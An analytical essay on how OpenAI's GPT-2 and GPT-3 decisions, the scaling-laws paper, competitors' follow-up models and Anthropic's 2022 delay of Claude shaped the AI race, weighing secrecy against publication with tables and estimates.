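The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and found that many of its settings worked without much change. They took the program that splits text into tokens from the small version that OpenAI had released. OpenAI had published few details of how it cleaned its training data, so they had to guess. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, then filtered out duplicates and very short documents. Their data differed from OpenAI's, but their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most of the standard tests.

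OpenAI withheld its training data, which prompted Brown graduate students to create a substitute. They released that data too, under the name OpenWebText. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) put the dataset's downloads at close to 500,000 a month.

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 influenced some other developers. The Grover team and Hugging Face adopted staged releases, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. OpenAI concluded that coordination was difficult but possible. MIT Technology Review reported that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, saw GPT-2 as a precedent for handling research with higher stakes, while Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, doubted that it merited the fanfare. Clark's view makes sense if OpenAI's aim was to practise restraint before it was needed.

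OpenAI did, however, publish a finding about scaling itself. In the abstract of the technical paper, Radford, Wu and colleagues stated that increasing the model's capacity improved its performance "in a log-linear fashion across tasks". This was an early, rough scaling law: each doubling of the model's size added roughly the same amount to its scores.

### A secret on a grain of rice

People at OpenAI apparently regarded scale as a secret to guard. The journalist Karen Hao reports in *Empire of AI* (2025) that staff said OpenAI's secret could be "written on a grain of rice", because it was the single word "scale". She also reports that strategy papers were so sensitive that their authors wrote them on a computer with no network connection.

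These accounts are hard to reconcile with the public record. By the end of February 2019, OpenAI had already said in an announcement on its website that more compute and data should make its language models better. Locking up a computer couldn't keep that idea secret, because it was already public.

The precautions make more sense if OpenAI was keeping secret how strongly it believed that bigger models work better and what it planned to do about it. Plenty of researchers had written as much, but very few would have bet most of a company's computing budget on a model a hundred times larger than the last one. A competitor reading a strategy paper would have learned that OpenAI was about to make that bet, how large it would be and when to expect the result. Such facts about OpenAI's lead and its next step can stay secret for a year or so even when the underlying idea is public.

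Hindsight may have affected Hao's evidence. She had reported on OpenAI since 2019 and interviewed Amodei that year, but she published her book after ChatGPT had made scaling famous. By then, people may have remembered a hunch as a clear secret. By Hao's own account, many of OpenAI's researchers doubted that a giant language model would work at all. OpenAI also had other reasons for secrecy, including fear of theft and a wish to stay ahead commercially.

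### Scale fast, release late

Hao also describes why OpenAI built GPT-3. GPT-2 had persuaded Amodei that scaling up language models might be the fastest path to AGI. But if OpenAI was right about the dangers of GPT-2, a much larger model would be more dangerous. Amodei argued, and Altman agreed, that OpenAI should still scale up as fast as possible but not release the result immediately. OpenAI would then have a capable model before anyone else and could use its lead to make the model safe, whereas a reckless competitor who got there first might deploy it at once.

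OpenAI's investor Microsoft was about to supply a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, and Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train a single model. At the time, researchers considered a model large if it had been trained on a few dozen chips. Some colleagues argued that growing the model in smaller steps would be more scientific and make the results easier to predict. Amodei insisted, and the other leaders backed him for different reasons. Hao writes that Sutskever wanted to test his ideas about scaling, co-founder Greg Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to be as ambitious as possible.

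The plan follows from the fear of a race if one also believes that others will build the same thing regardless. Altman had reasoned this way in May 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI and that someone other than Google should do it first. In the race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions without being overtaken, which supports part of the argument.

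An example with invented dates shows what the plan depends on. Suppose a rival working on its own would build a model like GPT-3 in month 36. OpenAI could build one in month 24 if it scales gradually, or in month 6 if it hurries. A rival that sees the finished model would need 18 months to build its own.

| OpenAI's approach | OpenAI has the model | Rival has the model | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
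| Gradual and silent | Month 24 | Month 36 | 12 months |
| Fast and silent | Month 6 | Month 36 | 30 months |
| Fast, and published at once | Month 6 | Month 24 | 18 months |

If OpenAI hurries and says nothing, it gets 30 months for safety work, and its rival gets the model no sooner than it otherwise would. Hao attributes this plan to Amodei, and on these assumptions it's consistent with fear of a race. If OpenAI hurries and then publishes, it still has a longer lead than under the gradual approach, but two developers have the model a year earlier than they otherwise would. Someone who cares only about OpenAI's lead would accept that trade, but someone who wants to delay competition between several developers with such models would not.

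Staying quiet about scaling was harder than it looks in the table. A lab that wants thousands of chips has to persuade somebody to pay for them, and the faster it scales, the more money it needs and the more people it has to convince that scaling works. According to Hao, Bill Gates was the only holdout on Microsoft's investment, and in April 2019 OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle to show him a larger version of GPT-2. He was impressed enough for the deal to go ahead.

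Staff also take what they know with them when they leave. Even if OpenAI had published nothing, a second company would have known how to build a model like GPT-3 once Amodei and several others who had led the work on it founded Anthropic.

Amodei had another argument for scaling that doesn't depend on competitors. He was overseeing work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. His team had started by teaching a simulated figure to do backflips. He told Hao in 2019 that to apply the method to anything as complicated as human values, they needed a language model that could have a meaningful conversation about them, and GPT-1 was too limited for this. The argument justifies building a better model than GPT-1, but not building the largest one possible in a single step, because gradual scaling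 would also have produced a model capable of that conversation.

Amodei's colleagues had suggested a more careful way to scale, but wanting a longer lead was a reason to reject it. So the plan involved some of the behaviour that makes a race dangerous, even if it was a sincere response to that danger.

### Why publish the scaling laws and GPT-3?

The plan required OpenAI to keep its results quiet long enough to use its lead. OpenAI published the scaling laws paper in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper that May, and in June it announced that outside developers could use GPT-3 through an online service.

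OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and code, but the two papers disclosed the idea of scaling, good evidence for it and much of the method. The GPT-3 paper also showed how far ahead OpenAI was. According to its abstract, the model had ten times as many parameters as any previous language model of its kind.

This is particularly puzzling because the same people were involved. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" lists ten authors, four of whom later co-founded Anthropic: Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. Brown was also first author on the GPT-3 paper. These four were the people best placed to object if anyone at OpenAI believed that news about scaling was dangerous.

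None of them seems to have explained publicly why OpenAI released the two papers, though Amodei has talked at length about discovering the trends. A first-hand account may still surface, but for now the possible reasons below are inferences, some better supported than others.

Publishing helped OpenAI attract researchers. Sutskever had given recruitment as the reason for sharing everything in the "short and possibly medium term", and in 2020 OpenAI was still competing for staff with Google and Facebook. Scientists generally want credit for their discoveries, and Kaplan was a professor at Johns Hopkins University as well as a researcher at OpenAI. Forbidding such people to publish their best result would have made them harder to recruit and keep. Sutskever's statement supports this explanation, although he wrote it four years earlier.

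OpenAI may also have thought the world needed to know about scaling. Amodei and Hernandez had already argued in 2018 that governments couldn't prepare for a trend they hadn't heard of. A formula that predicts the performance of future models would help them prepare even more. The GPT-3 paper also included a long discussion of misuse, bias and energy use. If this was the motive, OpenAI must have judged the benefit of the warning to outweigh the risk of encouraging competitors. There's no public record of anyone making that comparison.

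Another possibility is that nobody asked whether publishing would speed up a race. OpenAI had built its release process around misuse, and had spent most of 2019 checking whether people could use GPT-2 for propaganda or spam. A reviewer looking for that kind of harm would have passed the scaling laws paper without hesitation, since nobody can generate spam with a set of exponents, and for GPT-3 would have concentrated on who got access to the model. Such a review wouldn't cover the risk that a paper might change another company's budget. This explanation fits what OpenAI released and withheld very well, but there is no direct evidence for it.

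OpenAI's leaders may have wanted different things, in which case there was never a single policy on scaling for the papers to contradict. A company that wants to sell access to a model has to tell people it exists, and Brockman's interest in the company's profile and Altman's in a big success were both reasons to publish. Amodei's preference for not releasing the model immediately may have been one view among several, and it may have applied only to the model, not to the research.

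Finally, the authors may have thought that the papers revealed little. OpenAI had said publicly in 2018, and twice in 2019, that scaling works, and few people had acted on it. In early 2020, they could reasonably have expected another paper with graphs to have a similarly small effect. This defence is much weaker for the GPT-3 paper, which described results that nobody outside OpenAI had seen.

Critics in the AI safety community have accused Amodei's group of undoing its own secrecy by publishing papers that showed competitors how to speed up. They concede that the papers contained no dangerous details, but say the papers drew competitors' attention to scaling, which makes them what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Some add that OpenAI's early enthusiasm for openness did lasting damage by teaching researchers to expect labs to share their work, which made it harder for any lab to stop sharing.

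The people involved have said little in reply to criticism of these two papers. Paul Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback at OpenAI, has defended that work against a similar complaint by arguing that it had little downside. But that work is a method for training models to behave as people want, and his defence doesn't carry over to scaling laws. Critics say Amodei's team believed that another company would soon have scaled up language models anyway, which is the closest thing to a general reply.

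Some evidence supports that belief. Nvidia built a model larger than GPT-2 within six months, and a university could have afforded the measurements behind the scaling laws. But Nvidia's model was about five times the size of GPT-2, while GPT-3 was more than a hundred times its size. Hao argues that no other company was ready to spend on that scale, and that most hesitated even after GPT-3 was public.

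This belief also makes it hard to defend both the secrecy and the papers. If rivals were about to discover the power of scaling, publishing did little harm, but hiding the idea could have achieved little either. If hiding it was worth the trouble, publishing it in 2020 was a serious mistake by the same standard. Both decisions make sense only if OpenAI was mainly hiding what it planned to do next. By the time the GPT-3 paper came out, OpenAI had already done it, so the paper could no longer help a competitor do it first.

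## What did competitors do once GPT-3 was public?

For nearly a year, nobody announced a model comparable to GPT-3. In August 2020, about three months after the GPT-3 paper, people arguing online about whether a race had begun couldn't name a new model of the ordinary kind that was even a tenth of GPT-3's size. Then, between April 2021 and July 2022, ten models at least as large as GPT-3 came out.

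| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Trained | Announced | Months after GPT-3 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | Probably by October 2019 | May 2020 | 0 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei, with Peng Cheng Laboratory | 200 | – | April 2021 | 11 |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | 204 | – | May 2021 | 12 |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | 178 | – | August 2021 | 15 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | – | September 2021 | 16 |
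| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | – | October 2021 | 17 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | November to December 2020 | December 2021 | 19 |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 | – | December 2021 | 19 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | – | April 2022 | 23 |
| OPT-175B | Meta (formerly Facebook) | 175 | Until about January 2022 | May 2022 | 24 |
| BLOOM | BigScience, an international research collaboration | 176 | March to July 2022 | July 2022 | 26 |

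(The lags count calendar months from May 2020. A dash means that the training date is unclear.)

The order of the announcements is misleading. DeepMind finished training Gopher only seven months after the GPT-3 paper came out, then said nothing about it for a year. An outsider in the spring of 2021 would have thought OpenAI's nearest rivals were in China and South Korea, because they wouldn't have known that DeepMind, in London, had finished training Gopher the previous December.

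OpenAI had also waited to publish, probably for about seven months after it finished training GPT-3. A staff member told the researcher Toby Shevlane that the company had delayed the paper partly out of concern about AGI, and added that "it's months, it doesn't really count". DeepMind finished its own training run about 14 months after OpenAI did.

Parameter count is only a rough guide to how good these models were. Huawei's team, for example, trained PanGu-α with too little compute for its size. The table leaves out sparse models, which use only a small part of the network for each token. Google's Switch Transformer and the Chinese model Wudao 2.0, both from 2021, had over a trillion parameters, but those counts aren't comparable with GPT-3's.

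Competitors mostly caught up with GPT-3 without going far beyond it. Google's PaLM had three times as many parameters as GPT-3, which itself had more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Google trained PaLM on 780 billion tokens, which works out to about eight times GPT-3's compute. In the spring of 2022, a blogger complained in *Is the scaling race finally on* that developers had replicated GPT-3 "again and again" without publishing anything much larger. The blogger attributed this to DeepMind's new Chinchilla results, which favoured more text over more parameters.

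### What held the followers back

The most detailed study of how the technology spread is Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier published in December 2022. He examined nine models, including GPT-3, and tried to establish when the developer trained each one, how much compute it took, what it cost, and how many people worked on it. He used the developers' papers and asked researchers who had built such models. Where he found no figure, he estimated one, usually with a range he was 90 percent confident in. Cottier warns that the database behind the study is incomplete and that its sources aren't always the most reliable.

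Cottier calls a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicts text, uses all its parameters for every token, and took at least 10²³ operations to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. This definition includes Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, but not PanGu-α, which has 200 billion.

By this definition, developers built nine GPT-3-like models between GPT-3 and OPT-175B. Each developer changed something, such as the size, language or training method, rather than copying GPT-3 exactly, probably because a better model earns more credit than a copy. No developer made the weights of any of these models widely available.

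Meta was the first developer to deliberately replicate GPT-3. Cottier puts its lag at 23 months, one fewer than in the table, because the GPT-3 paper came out at the end of May 2020 and Meta's at the beginning of May 2022. Meta's model, OPT-175B, scored about 2 percent worse than GPT-3 on 14 tests that both developers used, close enough to just meet his threshold for an equally good model. He later added a note that OPT-175B was very likely a good deal less capable overall.

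Money was the main obstacle. Cottier estimates that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, and that OpenAI spent about $49 million on compute in total, including failed attempts and preliminary experiments. That total could plausibly be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million. By the time Meta trained OPT-175B, newer chips and better public tools had cut the cost of the final run to about $1.7 million. Meta also needed a core team of only 11 people, compared with 25 for GPT-3.

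The second obstacle was finding engineers who could keep a training run going across hundreds of chips. Data and ideas were much less of a problem. Collecting GPT-3's raw text would have cost well under $1 million, and most of the important ideas were in published papers.

Cottier also ranked what sped the followers up, putting publicity about GPT-3's abilities first, donated compute second and free software for training large models third. Publicity could help most even though money was the biggest obstacle, because different developers lacked different things. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data, but according to Rethink Priorities they didn't appreciate how useful a model like GPT-3 would be or how predictably larger models improve. A group of volunteers could be convinced of both and still lack the compute to train a model.

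OpenAI seems to have gained little time over rich rivals by withholding its code. Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had published the code for training GPT-3, Meta would have finished OPT-175B about two weeks sooner, and EleutherAI, a volunteer group with less experience, would have finished its largest model about two months sooner. Nvidia had been giving away similar software, Megatron-LM, since September 2019, and Meta, AI21 Labs, BigScience and EleutherAI all used it.

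The ranking of publicity is the most relevant result for the argument about silence, but it is also one of the most weakly supported. Cottier based it on how large a jump GPT-3 was, how much attention it got and what a few researchers told him. One of them, the former Google engineer Iulia Turc, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but doubted that it surprised people at the forefront of the field. Cottier was very unsure whether the excitement had changed any particular company's plans.

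### EleutherAI's argument

Some people concluded that there was nothing left to protect. EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat group for people who wanted to replicate GPT-3 in the open. When it started releasing its own models, critics worried about misuse. The group answered in *Why release a large language model*, a post that InfoQ (2021) attributes to EleutherAI co-founder Connor Leahy.

Leahy argued that more than 99 percent of the damage from GPT-3 "was done the moment the paper was published". The paper had shown that such a model was simple to build, and "the only secret was that it was possible". Anyone with enough money could now build one, and OpenAI itself had estimated that it was at most about six months ahead of a replication. Withholding models would therefore do little to stop well-funded dangerous actors, but it would stop researchers without money from studying how the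 models worked, including those who wanted to make them safer.

EleutherAI limited its argument for release to models whose abilities were already familiar. It said it wouldn't release a model far larger than any that existed, such as one with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what it might do.

OpenAI's six-month estimate was close, since DeepMind had its own model seven months after the paper. Some of the other evidence in the post was weaker. Leahy listed six projects to show that many well-funded developers were acquiring the technology. Two of them, Megatron-LM and Turing-NLG, were older than GPT-3 and at most a tenth of its size, and another two were sparse models. That leaves PanGu-α, which its developers hadn't trained enough, and HyperCLOVA.

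Leahy also argued that if volunteers with donated computers could build a model the size of GPT-3, just about anyone could. But EleutherAI never built one. Its largest model, GPT-NeoX-20B from February 2022, had 20 billion parameters and used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute. The cloud company CoreWeave lent the group chips for free but couldn't provide enough. Sid Black, one of the main contributors, thought there was a 40 to 50 percent chance that the team had the skills to build the full-sized model and lacked only the compute.

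This failure weakens the claim that anyone could build GPT-3 more than it weakens the claim that the secret was out. Someone worried about a race worries mainly about the companies that can afford to join it, and those companies could read the paper too. (The 99 percent figure doesn't come from any calculation.) But Leahy assumed that a company that read the paper would believe it and act on it.

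### A memo from OpenAI

DeepMind had heard the argument for scaling before OpenAI published it. Geoffrey Irving, a research lead in OpenAI's safety group, moved to DeepMind in October 2019. According to Hao, he soon circulated a memo he had brought from OpenAI. It argued that language alone might be enough to produce very capable AI, and that scaling up language models would be worthwhile. OpenAI published its scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May.

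Irving told Cottier that the Gopher team had started scaling up language models soon after he arrived. They wanted the models for safety research, especially on ways of aligning AI that depend on communicating with it in words. Amodei had given a similar reason at OpenAI for wanting a better model than GPT-1. So safety was at least part of the reason for acting on the idea. It had passed from one lab to its main rival through someone who worked on safety, which a rule against publishing would not have prevented.

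It is hard to tell how much effect the memo had. Hao writes that GPT-3 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language models, and Irving agreed that it "did add an organizational push". Irving didn't make clear whether the push came from the paper, the publicity or what people at DeepMind had heard earlier. But if the lab still needed a push, the memo alone probably hadn't convinced it.

The culture at DeepMind probably made it harder to win support for the memo. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, as quoted in a *Book review*, says Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as brute force without intelligence. *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, written by a former DeepMind researcher, says the lab definitely had the skill and resources to do it.

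### Researchers in 2020, executives after ChatGPT

Hao describes much the same pattern at other companies. GPT-3 excited their researchers, but executives changed course only after ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

People at Google were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had invented in 2017. Jeff Dean, then head of Google Research, urged his division to pool the compute from its scattered projects and train one giant model. Google's leaders didn't take up the idea until ChatGPT alarmed them into declaring a "code red". In April 2023, Google merged its Brain research team with DeepMind to avoid falling behind (Alba and Love, 2023).

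Google co-founder Sergey Brin has since confirmed parts of this account. In *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025), he said that the company "for sure messed up" by investing too little after the transformer paper. Search Engine Land's *Sergey Brin* quotes him as saying in the same answer that Google hadn't necessarily invested in scaling up compute and had been too scared to release chatbots because they "say dumb things".

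Dean described his own frustration in a 2026 conversation, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He recalled writing a half-page memo in which he argued that splitting Google's ideas and computers between separate teams was silly. Work on the joint model, Gemini, began in early 2023. One of the competing projects he mentioned was PaLM 2, which Google released in May 2023, so he probably wrote the memo well after the presentation that Hao describes.

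Researchers at Facebook also asked for the resources to build large language models after GPT-3. Their leaders weren't interested, so the researchers scraped together compute themselves. Hao reports that Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, disliked OpenAI's reliance on scale and expected it to reach its limits quickly. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, came to regret sitting out the trend, and after ChatGPT he committed the company's full resources to it.

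In China, companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Baidu began building large models after GPT-3, but they added this work to their existing research without suspending other projects. A Chinese AI researcher told Hao that no team in the country could have raised $1 billion for such a technology without a clear picture of what it would look like and be good for. ChatGPT gave investors there evidence that they could get their money back.

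Hao's account and the table can both be right, even though every model in the table came out before ChatGPT, because these models were cheap for the companies that built them. Cottier found that developers of GPT-3-like models needed roughly $1 million to $10 million for compute. Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent more than $30 billion on research and development in 2021, so a research division could train a very large model without the chief executive believing that scaling was the future of the company. Meta's replication fits this explanation, since eleven people completed it in 78 days, including 33 days of training.

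### Did GPT-3 end the secret?

One reading of these events is that once OpenAI had published GPT-3, scaling was no longer a secret and staying quiet about it was pointless. By 2021, any company could read about whether bigger models worked better. Developers in the United States, Britain, China, South Korea and Israel built models as large as GPT-3 within about two years, and the laboratory best placed to follow OpenAI did so in seven months.

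That is a good argument against hiding the basic idea after May 2020, but not against all later silence, because labs kept discovering new things. If DeepMind had kept its Chinchilla results secret in 2022, its competitors would presumably have gone on training oversized models for a while.

The other reading is that belief spread slowly and that a working product set off the race. The publicity around GPT-3 supports this. OpenAI deliberately made the paper dull and didn't write the blog post that normally accompanied its major results. For about six weeks, Google searches for "GPT-3" stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their later peak. Around 11 July, people with access to OpenAI's online service began showing on Twitter what the model could do, and searches peaked the following week. The most popular posts showed it writing working computer code. Most people paid attention only when they saw the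 model do something, even though the paper had been public since May.

ChatGPT had a similar effect on a much larger scale. Executives may have already accepted that larger models were better and still seen no product worth billions of dollars, so their reaction doesn't show that they had doubted scaling. Nobody could have predicted from a scaling law that millions of people would want to talk to a chatbot every day. In his answer, Brin mentioned both too little investment in compute and a fear of releasing the result, but he didn't say which was the more serious problem.

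Hindsight may also have affected these recollections, since researchers had more reason to bring up having asked for more compute in 2020 than having been unimpressed by GPT-3. Google's leaders had also allowed PaLM, which used eight times GPT-3's compute, so it would be too strong to say they "sat out" the period before ChatGPT.

GPT-3 prompted several companies to spend a few million dollars each, while ChatGPT prompted spending in the billions. The earlier spending still mattered, because it gave these companies experienced teams, training software and models they could turn into products. Google, for example, opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out. Bard ran on LaMDA, a language model that Google had been developing since before ChatGPT.

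### How much later would rivals have come?

The lags in the table don't measure how much publishing GPT-3 sped competitors up, because that depends on what they would have done otherwise, which we can only guess. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but it had already been scaling up and might have finished a similar model a little later without the paper.

Cottier is one of the few people to have given a numerical estimate of the effect of the GPT-3 and scaling laws papers. His best guess is that without them, somebody else would have taken another six months to discover the scaling laws or build a model with GPT-3's abilities, with a 90 percent range of 1 to 18 months. He gives the same figures for how much GPT-3 sped up the work at Google and DeepMind.

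He started by asking when people would have expected a model like GPT-3 just before it came out, and combined three answers:

| Basis of the estimate | Months after May 2020 | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth in the compute used to train AI models | 25 | 30% |
| The same growth, for models that use ten times more compute than average | 2 | 50% |
| The opinion of one researcher at an AI safety lab | 12 | 20% |

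The weighted average is

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

Cottier then used his own judgement to lower this to six months, because Turc hadn't found GPT-3 surprising and the major labs had become more interested in language models since 2018. A trend based on past training runs would not fully capture that increased interest.

Cottier shows how he made the calculation, and he had little evidence to go on. The first two estimates use the same data but differ by almost two years, depending on whether GPT-3 is compared with a typical model or an unusually expensive one. The 25-month figure is an average of five projections that range from 9 to 75 months. All of these projections estimate when a certain amount of compute would have become normal, not when a company would have decided to use it on a language model. Cottier also says that he knew almost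 nothing about what Google and DeepMind were planning at the time.

If six months is about right, secrecy could not have delayed competitors by much. In the earlier example with four rivals, the first took six months on average to discover scaling independently, and a year of secrecy delayed it by only 5.2 months. If the average were 18 months, the top of Cottier's range, the same year of secrecy would have delayed it by almost nine months.

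Others guessed that the effect was larger. In the online arguments after GPT-3, even a sceptic of OpenAI's importance allowed that it could be up to "a handful of years". A later critic of Anthropic's founders guessed that OpenAI had brought forward a product like ChatGPT by at least a few years. Neither offered a calculation. Both were also asking what would have happened if OpenAI had never scaled up language models, or had never existed, which is a broader question than Cottier's about what two papers had changed.

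Hao doesn't give a number, but her reporting supports the longer guesses. She concludes that OpenAI's approach depended on an unusual combination of wealthy founders, a strong ideology and Altman's talent for raising money. But she could only observe what companies did while OpenAI was already running the experiment. Google could wait to see how GPT-3 turned out, an option it wouldn't have had without OpenAI.

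Falling costs make a very long delay unlikely for a model of GPT-3's size. Cottier's figures imply that the final training run became about seven times cheaper in two years, mostly because of better chips. Some of the saving came from methods that others published after GPT-3, so the price would have fallen more slowly without GPT-3. But a researcher who needed an executive's approval to train such a model in 2020 might have been able to fund it from an ordinary research budget a few years later. This reasoning doesn't apply to a company's decision to spend billions on a chatbot.

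## Why did Anthropic hold back Claude in 2022, and what did the delay achieve?

Months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, and decided not to launch it. If it had, the rush of spending that followed ChatGPT might have started with Claude instead. It's easier than usual to see what a lab gave up by staying quiet, because OpenAI became famous within weeks of launching a similar product. The decision was part of a wider policy of keeping quiet about progress, which Anthropic explained only in March 2023.

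### Which research did Anthropic publish?

Several of Anthropic's founders had worked on the scaling laws and GPT-3 papers. At their new company they generally kept such work to themselves. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three areas:

| Area | What it covers | What Anthropic did with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Making models better at any sort of task, for example by making them more efficient | Generally kept them private |
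| Alignment capabilities | Training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless | Often published them |
| Alignment science | Checking whether models really behave as intended, and whether current methods will work on stronger ones | Often published them |

Anthropic said it kept capabilities research private because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also tried to be careful about demonstrating what its best models could do, even when it published nothing about how they worked. Demonstrations drew most people's attention to GPT-3, which suggests why a lab might worry about them separately.

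The policy didn't stop Anthropic from telling people that scaling works, and rivals could have used what it published to justify larger budgets. In *Core views*, Anthropic estimated that GPT-3 had used about 250 times as much compute as GPT-2, and that the best models of 2023 had used roughly 50 times as much as GPT-3. It thought the largest models might use 1,000 times more within five years, which many of its staff felt could bring them to human level at most tasks. It also noted that training a model still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope, so spending had plenty of room to grow.

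In 2019, the founders might have considered such passages hazardous. In March 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, Anthropic wrote that its motto had been "show, don't tell", and that it was now explaining its views because more people had become aware of AI progress. So it spoke freely about scaling once the idea was widely known, but kept its methods private.

Safety research and capabilities research are hard to separate, because a method that makes a model better behaved often makes it more useful too. In an online discussion of the policy, one reader said that much of what made Claude impressive presumably came from reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Anthropic counted as alignment research. The reader suggested that if Claude was too impressive to show, perhaps Anthropic should also hold back some research on similar methods.

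A second example came from interpretability, the attempt to work out what a neural network is computing. A Stanford lab published Hyena, a network designed to handle long texts with much less compute than a transformer, and cited several of Anthropic's interpretability results as motivation for its design choices. Research that Anthropic published to make models easier to understand had helped the lab try to build a more efficient one.

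An Anthropic researcher said it wouldn't be responsible to discuss in detail what the company considered safe to publish, and described only the procedure. Staff don't assume any research area is automatically safe to publish. They consider each release separately and weigh its expected benefit for safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities. Difficult cases go through a formal review for information hazards.

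There is a decent argument for refusing to say more, because competitors could learn where to look from a list of the kinds of results Anthropic thought too useful to publish. This is Bostrom's attention hazard again. But without the criteria, outsiders can't check whether the company applies them consistently, or how much of what it withholds it would have kept as a trade secret anyway.

### From a working model to a public launch

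In April 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led a $580 million funding round for Anthropic, according to Singh (2026) in *Anthropic*, an article for the Indian magazine *Open*. The company had only about 50 employees at the time.

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022. Perrigo (2024), in the *Time* profile *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy*, reports that the company finished the chatbot that summer, about three months before ChatGPT came out. The two accounts may describe different stages. Developers first train a language model on ordinary text and then train it further to act as an assistant, so Anthropic could have had the underlying model in spring and a finished chatbot in summer, though this is only a guess.

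Anthropic's team was in awe of Claude. Employees discussed on Slack whether to release it, and some wanted to wait. According to Singh, they worried that if Claude succeeded, other labs would have a strong reason to rush out their own chatbots and might spend less time testing the models that came next. Amodei shared enough of this fear to hold Claude back, and Anthropic continued testing it internally.

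FTX, Anthropic's main investor, collapsed on 11 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, so Anthropic lost its chance to be first.

Even then, Anthropic didn't launch Claude immediately. It formally introduced the chatbot in March 2023, after a handful of partners, including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo, had been testing it for months. Anthropic said in *Core views* that it was now releasing Claude because publicly available systems had come closer to matching it.

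The length of the delay depends on when Claude was ready and which launch one counts to. If Claude was ready at the end of April, Anthropic held it back for seven months before ChatGPT's release, or more than ten months before Claude's own public launch. If it was ready at the end of August, the delay was three months or a little over six. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the delay was "roughly six months", which best fits the August date if he was counting up to Claude's launch. The delay could have postponed a race only until ChatGPT's release, because the race had begun by then.

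### How the explanation changed

Anthropic's first public explanation, in March 2023, was that it had prioritised using Claude for safety research over releasing it. *Core views* gives this as an example of the company's care about demonstrating frontier abilities, which clearly implies a wish not to speed up progress. It also warns that rapid progress might trigger races that lead companies or countries to deploy untrustworthy systems, but it doesn't say outright that Anthropic held Claude back to avoid starting a race.

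Perrigo reported in 2024 that Amodei chose to continue safety testing instead of releasing Claude because he was worried about the consequences of a release and wanted to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei said in the interview, "but it's not totally clear-cut."

By February 2026, Amodei was giving fear of a race as the main reason for holding Claude back. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him from investor Nikhil Kamath's podcast, where he said Anthropic didn't release Claude because it feared a release would "kick off an arms race" and leave too little time to build such systems safely.

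All three accounts mention safety, but in different senses. Safety research uses the model to study how AI systems behave. Anthropic could have continued it after a launch, though running a public chatbot would have occupied much of its 50-person staff. Safety testing checks whether a particular model is fit to release, so it justifies waiting only until the tests are finished. In 2026, Amodei spoke of having more time to make later systems safe, which is the reason for not wanting to speed up a race.

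Some evidence suggests that avoiding a race was already a motive before ChatGPT started one, though a sceptic could say it became the main reason only after ChatGPT had made the decision look far-sighted. The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern says he discussed Anthropic's plans with Amodei in late October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and that they talked at length about a policy for avoiding an arms race. Gwern described the conversation publicly only much later, so this evidence depends on his memory.

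Anthropic's founders still appear to stand by the choice. The company went public in November 2026, and Singh reports that the founders have told investors there is one decision they are prepared to make again. The article mentions this alongside its account of Anthropic letting ChatGPT go first. Founders who are selling shares have an obvious interest in presenting an expensive decision as proof of character, so their statement is better evidence of how they want the company to be seen than of what they thought in 2022.

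### A few months, at a high price

Amodei's own estimate of the benefit is modest. He told Kamath that "probably the world gained a few months".

How much the delay achieved depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had launched first. Anthropic was little known, and the public might have paid Claude much less attention than it later paid ChatGPT. Executives at Google and Meta might have ignored it, as they had largely ignored GPT-3. If there was a 50 percent chance that an early Claude would have set off the same reaction as ChatGPT, then holding it for three to seven months postponed the race by about one and a half to three and a half months on average. The 50 percent is invented, but the gain can't have been much more than seven months on any assumption, because ChatGPT's launch set off the race anyway.

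There is no evidence that the delay slowed any competitor's work. OpenAI released its chatbot anyway, and a lab is unlikely to slow down because a rival is holding back a model it doesn't know exists. At best, the delay postponed when executives and investors saw what a chatbot could do.

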